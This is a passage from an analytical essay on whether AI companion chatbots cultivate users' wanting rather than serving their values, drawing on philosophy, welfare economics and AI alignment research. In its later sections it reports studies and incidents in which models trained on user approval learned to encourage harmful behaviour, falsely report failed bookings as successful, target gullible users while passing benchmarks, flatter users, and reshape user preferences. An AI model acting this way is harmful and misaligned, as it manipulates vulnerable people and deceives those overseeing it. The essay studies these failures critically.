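In Watson's own account, to value something is to judge it worth having or doing. For example, a losing squash player may badly want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket without thinking it at all worth doing. Watson later conceded that people sometimes wholeheartedly do what they do not judge best. A man who plays cards with a chatbot past midnight may cheerfully admit that sleep would be better for him and still stand by his choice to keep playing.

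The philosopher Scanlon notes that a desire might also belong to a person because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, even if she did not freely adopt it. A learner might look for signs of this outside the app, such as concert tickets bought by someone who discovered the music through a recommender. But such signs could also reflect an obsession, since people can rearrange their lives around those too.

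None of these accounts so far depends on how a person acquired her attitudes. Alfred Mele imagined Ann, a devoted philosopher who formed her values over many years, and Beth, a colleague with other interests. Brainwashers secretly give Beth values just like Ann's, and she endorses them on reflection. Both women would pass any test of present endorsement, but Mele holds that only Ann's values are her own.

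John Christman proposed a test for whether a desire is a person's own. Roughly, it is her own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect rationally, and the process must not have undermined her reflection. Most acquired tastes pass. The test is less convincing when a bad process has a good result. Suppose a friend lies to get a drinker to an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting, and the drinker would have refused to go had he known. Ten years later he is sober and glad of it. Read strictly, Christman's test counts against treating his wish to stay sober as his own.

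A log is unusually useful for applying these historical accounts because it records what the system showed the user at every step. Nobody has such a record of how their parents shaped them. An operator could show Marta how her attachment to Enzo developed and ask whether she objects to any of it, although her answer would be evidence that the log did not contain.

### Cue-triggered mistakes

Economists have traditionally inferred what is good for people from what they choose. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) departed from this by treating addicts' drug use as often a mistake. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) explains the model for general readers. A person is always in either a cold mode or a hot mode. In the cold mode he chooses what he prefers, which may include the drug, but in the hot mode he takes the drug regardless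 of his preferences. Past use and present cues make the hot mode more likely. He knows this, so he may avoid parties or check himself into a clinic.

Their evidence includes a finding that 70% of smokers in 2000 said they wanted to quit completely. That year, 41% stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit, but only 4.7% managed more than three months.

Consumption data alone cannot show how often such mistakes occur, so Bernheim and Rangel suggest adding data on intentions. A preference learner could ask Marta each afternoon whether she intended to talk to Enzo that evening, then decide at random whether to send his message. Suppose that on 100 afternoons she intends not to talk to him. She receives a message on 60 of those evenings and talks to him on 24 of the 60 (40%). She also talks to him on 4 of the 40 evenings without a message (10%). At the 10% rate, she would have talked to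 him on 6 of the 60 evenings anyway, so the messages produced about 18 conversations.

The learner could classify those 18 conversations as mistakes only by assuming that her afternoon intentions express her values. She may instead have changed her mind for a good reason, for example because the message answered a question she had been puzzling over.

The best remedy depends on the model. Someone in the hot mode pays little attention to price, so a tax can cost addicts money without preventing many mistakes. In Bernheim and Rangel's preliminary simulations, which leave out harm to other people, the best policy for a substance resembling cigarettes was a subsidy of 17% of the price. Gruber and Köszegi also thought people smoked too much, but recommended a higher tax. Bernheim and Rangel see more promise in removing cues, which can prevent mistakes while hardly restricting people who choose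 deliberately.

### Choices made under suitable conditions

Bernheim and Rangel's more general proposal works directly with choices and needs no theory of the preferences behind them. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options. The ancillary condition d is a circumstance of the choice, such as its timing or the order of the options, that may affect behaviour but that the analyst does not treat as part of the options. The analyst then selects a set G of situations in which choices will count as evidence of welfare, and ranks options as follows:

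x P* y if, in every situation in G that offers both x and y, the person does not choose y.

Leaving aside occasional exceptions, Marta's choices might look like this:

| Situation | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Planning on Sunday | An evening without Enzo |
| An evening with no message | An evening without Enzo |
| An evening with a message | An evening with Enzo |

If G contains all three situations, P* ranks neither kind of evening above the other. If the analyst removes the evenings with a message, the evening without Enzo is better. If he keeps only those evenings, the evening with Enzo is better.

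Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles, so it cannot rank x above y, y above z and z above x. It also cannot rank any alternative above something the person chose over it in a situation in G. The analyst can therefore call a choice a mistake only if there are grounds for excluding it from G and choices in the remaining situations contradict it.

In their view, good grounds for exclusion include evidence that the person misperceived her options because she overlooked something or wrongly forecast the consequences. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into a street where the traffic comes from the right. The visitors want to cross safely, and we can recognise the mistake without a theory of their deeper values.

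A learner that applied this to a log would first have to identify which circumstances belong to the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a circumstance would stay the same if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. Marta would still be lonely if somebody else chose for her, so talking to Enzo on a lonely evening is a different option from talking to him on a busy one. The timing of his message affects how she chooses, but if the message contains a story she would enjoy discussing, it also changes the conversation she can have.

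The learner would also need evidence that the message distorts her view of the options. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs trigger dopamine directly, so the brain learns to forecast far more pleasure than the drug provides. With other goods, the forecast normally matches experience. Because a chatbot isn't a drug, their argument doesn't apply to it without further evidence.

Asking people to predict their enjoyment could provide evidence of misperception. If Marta predicts 8 out of 10 when a message arrives and later reports 5, but predicts accurately on other evenings, that is a good reason to exclude the evenings with messages from the learner's data. If she correctly predicts 5 and talks to Enzo anyway, she hasn't misperceived anything. Bernheim and Rangel allow that being unable to carry out a desired course of action may also be relevant, but a learner can use this only with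 prior information about which course she desires.

Real choices also vary. Marta talked to Enzo on 4 of the 40 evenings without a message, and one such evening is enough to stop P* from ranking the evening without him higher. The learner therefore needs a rule for deciding which exceptions are noise. It also needs some choices to remain after excluding the suspect ones, and very few may remain if the operator sends a message every evening. For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel propose using the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. A holdout could supply such choices for heavy users of a chatbot. The tests that characterise the model in *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* also require other data as well as choice data.

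### The charge of paternalism

Many people would object to an analyst sorting a user's choices in this way at all. In an invented dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, Randy, a libertarian executive at a technology company, makes this objection. If people spend every spare second watching cat videos, he thinks the company should show them more, and he calls a colleague patronising for wanting to nudge them towards poetry. Another executive proposes minimising the regret people feel when they look back. The objection is that they might have regretted a different life even more, or may feel no regret only because they don't know what they missed.

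Bernheim and Rangel take the objection seriously but reject it in the case of addiction. They grant that fans of the rock band Hoobastank might benefit from listening to Vivaldi, but say this doesn't justify taxing Hoobastank. They also recall that clinicians used to classify homosexuality as a psychiatric disorder, mainly because it departed from a perceived norm and without hard evidence of any fault in how people made decisions. They therefore want strong scientific evidence before anyone sets a person's choices aside.

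Acquired tastes make the objection stronger. Many people dislike their first olive, but are increasingly drawn to olives as they learn to appreciate them. Few people worry much about a man who reads Tolstoy until two in the morning, even if he is as tired at work as someone who stays up with a chatbot. An analyst who attributes the reader's late nights to valuing and the chatbot user's to wanting needs a better reason than that novels are more prestigious.

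The objection is strongest when the user has no complaint. If she enjoys the chatbot and still defends her use after seeing the full record, an outsider has little evidence for calling it mere wanting. The objection is weaker when she has tried to stop and failed, because her attitudes then conflict and deferring to her behaviour favours one of them. It also applies more to closing a service, which takes an option away from people who value it, than to having the operator stop sending messages, which removes only the operator's own prompting.

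### When the AI shapes the endorsement

Deferring to users who defend their use is reasonable only if the system did not produce the defence. Suppose Enzo has told Marta for months that few people let themselves be so open, and that her friends' doubts about him show how guarded they are. When researchers ask about him, she says that her conversations with him are worthwhile and that she wants to be someone who makes time for them. She satisfies both Frankfurt's condition and Watson's, but she learned her reasons from Enzo.

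The same problem of separating value from wanting then arises when she reflects. Let r(h) be the part of her endorsement that rests on what she has learned from experience, and b(h) the part the system produced in other ways, such as by flattery or repetition. We can observe only the sum r + b in her answers, just as we can observe only v + w in her returns.

A holdout would show how much exposure changed people's endorsement in total. Suppose two randomly assigned groups read the same transcripts. In the group that has used a character like Enzo for six months, 70% say such evenings are well spent, compared with 40% in the holdout, so exposure raised the figure by 30 percentage points. Flattery may have won the users over, or they may have learned something about this kind of company that no transcript could teach.

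Lang describes a related danger, the Interference Problem. He imagines a personalised AI adviser that models the person its user wants to become and helps her become that person. People tend to give machines too much authority, so she may accept a false description of her values and then change to fit it. Lang thinks designers can manage this danger, for instance by having the adviser state facts in minimally biasing ways by default. He adds that advertisers, friends and family already influence us, often without our consent. This is a fair reply when the user has asked the adviser for help with her values, but it is less reassuring when the operator earns more if she reaches a particular conclusion and can test on thousands of other users which wording leads people to it.

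### Anchoring on earlier values

If the system may have influenced a user's later judgements, a learner could keep to the values she had at the start. Lang calls this dropping anchor, and contrasts it with chasing the horizon, which means adopting whatever values she professes now. He considers a lapsed vegetarian who tells her AI adviser that she doesn't recognise herself in its model of her. The model may have been wrong all along, her values may have changed, or she may still hold her old values and be making excuses for breaking them.

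Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks what has changed and why, and expects a fuller explanation if the change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated. If the user feels that she has betrayed her principles, this suggests that she still holds them, while feeling estranged from them suggests a real change. Lang treats these feelings as evidence, which other evidence can outweigh.

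This approach seems well suited to sudden reversals, but a chatbot can change someone gradually. If it raises the time Marta considers reasonable by half a minute a night, no single step needs explaining, but after 180 nights the increase totals 90 minutes. Comparing her present view with her original one would reveal the drift, while asking her to explain it might produce only the reasons Enzo gave her.

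If someone recorded her values before she used this chatbot, anchoring to them avoids the chatbot's influence, but not that of the advertisers and other apps that shaped her earlier. Anchoring also holds people to their old values after their circumstances change. A learner anchored to what the widower said while he was married would limit his conversations to ten minutes a week.

A looser anchor would fix the kinds of influence a person accepts and leave her conclusions open. Before using the chatbot, Marta might say that it may change her mind by showing her new things, but not by making her feel guilty. She could then come to love poems she would once have mocked, but a character who reproached her for leaving would break her rule. This seems the most defensible form of anchoring, because it protects her from some kinds of manipulation without ruling out learning. It can still be too strict,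 since someone who had ruled out every appeal to guilt might later decide, with good reason, that a friend's reproach had done her good.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is unclear what it means to align an AI system with a person's preferences when those preferences change. It proposes holding a general-purpose assistant to the standards of a good assistant instead. Someone could then object to a chatbot that makes its user feel guilty for going to bed, and would not first have to decide which of the user's judgements is right. People would still have to agree on what a good assistant does, which is another normative question.

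### Marta's evenings under each standard

Marta originally downloaded the chatbot for company in the evenings, at a time when she thought poetry was for show-offs. She discovered the poems by asking about a line in a song. Enzo's messages, meanwhile, came to arrive at the hour when she was most likely to be alone, and he began to say that he was hurt whenever she left. During a month without the chatbot, she bought a book of poems and did not miss him. The standards give these verdicts on whether she values each part of her evenings:

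| Standard | Evidence | Poems | Enzo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run self | On Sundays she plans poems and early nights | Yes | No |
| Self before exposure | She wanted company and looked down on poetry | No | Yes |
| Self after withdrawal | She went on reading and did not miss Enzo | Yes | No |
| Present endorsement (Frankfurt, Watson) | She defends both when asked | Yes | Yes |
| History of the attitude (Christman) | Seeing the record, she is content with how the poems began and angry about the reproaches | Yes | No |
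| Cue-triggered mistakes | She reads when she intends to, but most of her unplanned talks with Enzo follow a message | Yes | Mostly no |
| Choices on evenings without messages | She reads, and seldom talks to Enzo | Yes | No, if the exceptions are noise |

Most of the standards count against Enzo, but they are not independent. The long-run self, the self after withdrawal and both of Bernheim and Rangel's methods, as applied here, depend on the idea that Marta judges better at a distance from his messages. Someone who believes that she can appreciate his company only while she has it would reject all four. Her judgement from before exposure is weak evidence in his favour, because she wanted company without knowing what his would be like. The case for the poems is stronger, because the only judgement against them comes from a time when she had hardly read any.

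None of the judgements in Enzo's favour supports his reproaches. Marta wanted company when she downloaded the chatbot, and she still defends his company, but the operator could stop the reproaches without removing him.

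## What a preference learner should do while the explanations remain tied

An experiment that could separate value from wanting takes months, and in the meantime the chatbot still has to do something every evening. In the evening-message example, a session after four months of messages is worth +1 to the user if value grew and −1 if wanting grew. Let π be the probability that value grew. On average, another session is then worth

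π × 1 + (1 − π) × (−1) = 2π − 1

and stopping is worth 0. The operator should carry on if π is above 0.5 and stop if it is below.

Because the two explanations predict the same user choices, further use of the chatbot won't change π. For an operator who starts with π = 0.6, continuing is the better choice, with an average value of +0.2 per session, but there is still a 40% chance that these sessions make users worse off.

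### What it is worth to find out

An operator who knew whether value had grown would carry on only if it had, which is worth π per session on average. At π = 0.5, that is 0.5, while the best choice without knowing is worth 0, so knowing adds 0.5 per session. At π = 0.6, the choice is worth 0.6 with knowledge and 0.2 without it, so knowing adds 0.4. An operator who is already 95% sure would gain only 0.05.

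At 731 sessions per 1,000 user-evenings, a gain of 0.4 units per session adds up to about 292 units per evening for every 1,000 users. The cost of an experiment depends on how many people take part, not on how many later benefit, so a large service has a strong reason to run the protocol described earlier.

Experiments are sometimes wrong, which makes them less useful. Suppose an experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever explanation is true. At π = 0.6, an operator who followed its result would gain 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4 per session, or 0.2 more than by guessing. If the experiment were right only 60% of the time, it would be useless, because a result in favour of wanting would lower π only to 0.5, which gives the operator no reason to stop.

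All these gains go to users. A company that earns money from each session loses revenue if the experiment shows that it should stop, so it may decline to pay for the experiment even if the answer would be well worth having. That is a reason for regulators or outside researchers to demand the experiment.

### Why a learner that ignores the tie cultivates wanting

Suppose a learner treats return visits as a direct measure of value, so its estimate of value is really v + w, where v is genuine value and w is cultivated wanting. It tests two changes. Clearer answers raise v by 0.3 and leave w unchanged. A teaser at the end of each chat lowers v by 0.1, because it is slightly annoying, and raises w by 0.6. The learner's estimate rises by 0.3 for the clearer answers and 0.5 for the teaser, so it adopts the teaser. After ten changes like the teaser, its estimate has risen by 5 and the true value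 has fallen by 1.

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) describes a simulation in which this happens. A simulated person walks around a grid looking for places that meet the five needs in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which range from shelter to self-actualisation. He heads for the most attractive place he remembers for meeting his lowest unmet need. Each place has a salience, which determines how attractive it is, and a replenishment rate, which determines how fast it meets the need. Salience corresponds roughly to wanting, and replenishment rate to value. Lehman measured flourishing by the average number of needs met.

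In the first experiment, he added places that strongly attracted the person but met the person's need to belong only slowly. The person lingered there while other needs built up again, and made less progress towards the higher needs. Engagement was higher and flourishing lower than on the original grid, and flourishing fell further when the places met the need more slowly. The differences in flourishing, averaged over 40 runs, were statistically significant (p < 0.00001).

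In the second experiment, an optimiser started from a grid that served the person well and adjusted the number, salience and replenishment rate of the places for belonging. When it optimised for flourishing, engagement rose too. When it optimised for engagement, both measures rose at first, so an early check on the person's well-being would have found no problem. The optimiser then settled on many attractive places that barely met the need for belonging, and flourishing fell.

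Lehman's result depends on his assumption that what attracts a person can differ from what benefits them, and he describes the result as intuitive given his assumptions. The simulated person also follows the same rules throughout, so the optimiser exploits an attraction the person already has, which is simpler than making them more sensitive to it.

### Models trained on users' approval

Language models can learn to exploit ratings in the same way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed without the user seeing it.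 Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging the harmful behaviour and the booking chatbot was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

In those experiments, every user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", giving them backgrounds that suggested gullibility or overdependence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and treated everyone else appropriately. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before training.

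If sessions are worth +1 to 98% of users and −1 to the rest, the average is +0.96, so an operator with a single π for the whole population would continue them. The operator needs separate estimates of π for the users most likely to be susceptible.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead. Reading the model's reasoning would not help much either, because it almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user.

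The simulated users were language models following prompts, so the experiments don't show how often real people reward such replies. Conversations also lasted only one or two turns, so no user had time to develop a craving. The chatbot was instead raising m, the distortion in ratings.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed.

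Like the A/B test mentioned earlier, OpenAI's other tests generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this work part of its launch process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It began a full rollback on 28 April.

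The thumbs data and the A/B test both depended on v + m, so neither could reveal a rise in m. The testers' unease was a different kind of evidence, and OpenAI gave it too little weight. The company has since committed to blocking launches based on such qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good. This is a sensible response to the tie because it lets evidence from outside the log change the decision.

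Another of OpenAI's promises is less convincing. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help where flattery grows tiresome or bad advice eventually does visible damage. But in the evening-message example, ratings rise for four months whether the messages became more valuable to users or users only came to want them more, so long-term ratings would not separate the two explanations.

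### When the system can change what people prefer

The problem so far has been that a learner mismeasures value. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* what a system should aim for if it knows people's preferences perfectly but can also change them.

In the standard model of a learning system, one reward function scores every action. Their model instead uses a reward function R_θ that depends on the person's cognitive state θ at each step, which includes whatever affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs, tastes and moods. Each action affects both the world and her next state, so the same action can be good by one of her reward functions and bad by another.

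Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterward. Leaving him alone is worth 0. Showing him conspiracy theories gives a running total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. No policy is best by both reward functions, because the original Bob never wants to see this material and the converted Bob always does.

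Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that people would welcome. If a woman disliked lute music until a recommender taught her to love it, her reward functions could have exactly the same values as Bob's. Even complete knowledge of those functions would not be enough to determine whether the system had educated or manipulated her.

They also prove that the incentive in Bob's case is common. Suppose a system can permanently change someone's reward function, and her average score afterwards would be higher than any average achievable without the change. If the system adds up her scores as she gives them and plans far enough ahead, its best policy is always to change her. For example, if the change lowers her satisfaction by 20 units once and then raises it by 0.2 every evening, it will have made up the loss after 100 evenings. OpenAI's plan to give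 more weight to long-term satisfaction could strengthen this kind of incentive.

A system that plans only one step ahead also has a problem, because it keeps serving clickbait that gets clicks now even though it loses users' trust later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid this. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people badly.

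They then compare eight objectives a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores every earlier objection, so manipulation can pay even within one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Holds her to old preferences and may make her later self miserable |
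| Natural shifts | The person's as she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her develop better than that, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how she develops | Rules out beneficial influence and often leaves little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
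| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluation she could come to have | Allows only what none of them ranks below inaction, which may be nothing |

Their example of Derek shows the weakness of the initial-reward objective most clearly. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition motivates him to write. He becomes a poet and hates the life, but the system keeps pushing him because the original Derek would have approved.

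Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), which gives each of a person's possible selves a veto. This would stop the system from converting Bob, but it could also stop Marta's chatbot from introducing her to Italian poems, if the Marta who thought poetry was for show-offs would have preferred no chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* argues that the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

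Carroll and colleagues assume the system has access to all these reward functions and to how its actions change them. A learner facing the tie can't even determine whether Bob has come to prefer conspiracy theories or merely feels a stronger pull towards them.

### Acting without an answer

A learner could keep its uncertainty explicit and attribute only part of any rise in returns to value. But if it credits 60% of every rise, it still prefers the teaser to the clearer answers, by 0.30 to 0.18. It needs a separate estimate for each change. With 90% for clearer answers and 20% for teasers, the scores become 0.27 and 0.10, and it correctly prefers the clearer answers. These percentages have to come from experiments, psychology or judgement, because they can't be estimated from the log. They will be open to dispute, and a company that profits from returns has a reason to set them high.

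Leaving engagement out of the objective removes the direct reward for wanting. A chatbot could learn instead from whether its answers were correct and whether independent experts found them useful. Dropping engagement also discards some good information, since people do stop using things that don't help them, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If managers choose between versions of the chatbot by comparing return rates, they are still selecting for wanting, even if no training run rewards it. The same could happen with any feedback that people's weaknesses distort, which Williams and colleagues suspect includes paid annotators' ratings.

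Some researchers keep engagement as an objective but add a second one that opposes it. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated users who act partly from habit and partly from planning. One module of their recommender earned a point whenever a user accepted content. The other earned a point when the user avoided it and lost one for prolonged use. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

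When the recommender only maximised engagement, most users for whom content was highly addictive developed addiction-like behaviour. Adding the second module reduced this, but many users eventually left. When both modules learned from every interaction, balanced use became more stable, although some addiction persisted under difficult conditions. The simulation is set up so that prolonged use harms people. An operator who applied the same penalty to real users would be assuming that long sessions have little value, and would discourage a student absorbed in a Spanish conversation as much as someone who couldn't put the phone down.

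Limiting the system's influence can be more selective. The operator in the evening-message example could keep the service open but stop sending messages. Under the earlier assumption that only wanting needs a cue, users would then have sessions on 73% of evenings if value grew and 27% if wanting grew, with these results per evening:

| | If value grew | If wanting grew | Average at π = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
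| Keep the messages | +0.73 | −0.73 | +0.15 |
| Keep the service, stop the messages | +0.73 | −0.27 | +0.33 |
| Close the service | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stopping the messages is better than closing the service whenever π is above 0.27. If the assumption is wrong and users who value the chatbot do need the reminder, they could lose up to 0.46 units an evening. That loss seems acceptable for a default, since a user who misses the messages can ask for them back.

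Broader limits on influence are harder to set. *Constructive Alignment* suggests letting a system act only if the conflict it causes between a person's immediate wants and deeper commitments stays below some threshold and she doesn't reject the outcome in hindsight. Both limits would catch a chatbot whose users resent it. But a chatbot could satisfy the first by persuading Marta to stop caring about early nights, which would remove the conflict. The second relies on her final judgement, so it shares the weakness of the final-reward objective.

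The operator could also ask users what they want from the system. The answers can distinguish people whose logs look identical, and a question such as "Do you want a message tomorrow?" takes little effort to answer. But people ignore most prompts, as they did on MovieLens, and those most attached to a companion may defend it most warmly. *Constructive Alignment* adds that asking people about their preferences helps to shape them. Someone who has to say every night whether she is spending too long on an app may start to think that she is. It is better to ask rarely, and to ask permission for particular practices before people experience them.

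### What developers measure

AI companies have begun to measure emotional reliance. Some of OpenAI's interest dates from 2024, when outside testers tried a new voice mode for ChatGPT. According to an article on the MIT Media Lab website, they told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI then worked with MIT researchers to analyse survey responses from more than 4,000 users.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's most detailed figures on exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened attachment. Platformer calculated that the user figure was about 1.2 million people a week.

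OpenAI acknowledges that rare events are hard to count and that a useful detector will produce false alarms. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are unhealthily attached, and a detector finds 800 of them but also flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 1,800 people, more than half of them wrongly.

The company also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut ChatGPT's unsatisfactory replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations, automated graders found that 97% of the updated model's replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 50%. Clinicians judged that the updated model gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71–77% of the time across the mental-health topics they reviewed. OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models.

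These tests assess what the chatbot writes. OpenAI describes one as checking that the model doesn't produce content that breaks the company's policies on unhealthy dependence. A chatbot that passes is less likely to tell a lonely man that it needs him, which reduces one plausible cause of cultivated wanting. But the score doesn't measure whether his wish to return has grown or faded.

Anthropic looked for signs of dependence in about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Its indicators included treating Claude as a romantic partner and saying things such as "I can't get through my day without you." The Decoder reports that attachment appeared in about one in 1,200 interactions and dependency in one in 2,500. A blind man who uses a chatbot to read his post and medicine labels might say he can't get through the day without it, and he would be describing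 something he values. Someone with a strong urge to open the app may never mention it.

*Who's in Charge?*, a research paper on real-world AI chats, found that users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to undermine their autonomy. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* adds that users tended to rate such conversations poorly later, especially when they believed they had acted on Claude's output and regretted it. This suggests that immediate approval is distorted in ways that later experience can correct. The evidence is weaker for attachment, because a user who acts on bad advice may see it go wrong, while someone who grows too fond of an AI companion may have no comparable event to learn from.

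Other measures from Anthropic cover parts of the problem. In Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), an Anthropic researcher said that users' expressed feelings often became more positive during a conversation, but that this didn't establish a lasting benefit. Anthropic says its published well-being tests focus on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. In a 2026 study of personal guidance, it reports that its model Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Less flattery should mean less distortion in ratings, although the study doesn't measure how much distortion remains.

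None of these measures can tell the explanations apart, because none compares similar users with different exposure histories while measuring what they want separately from what they value. The companies could add such comparisons to changes they already make. OpenAI, for example, has introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It could show them to a random half of users, see who stops, and ask both groups the next day whether they were glad about how they spent the evening.
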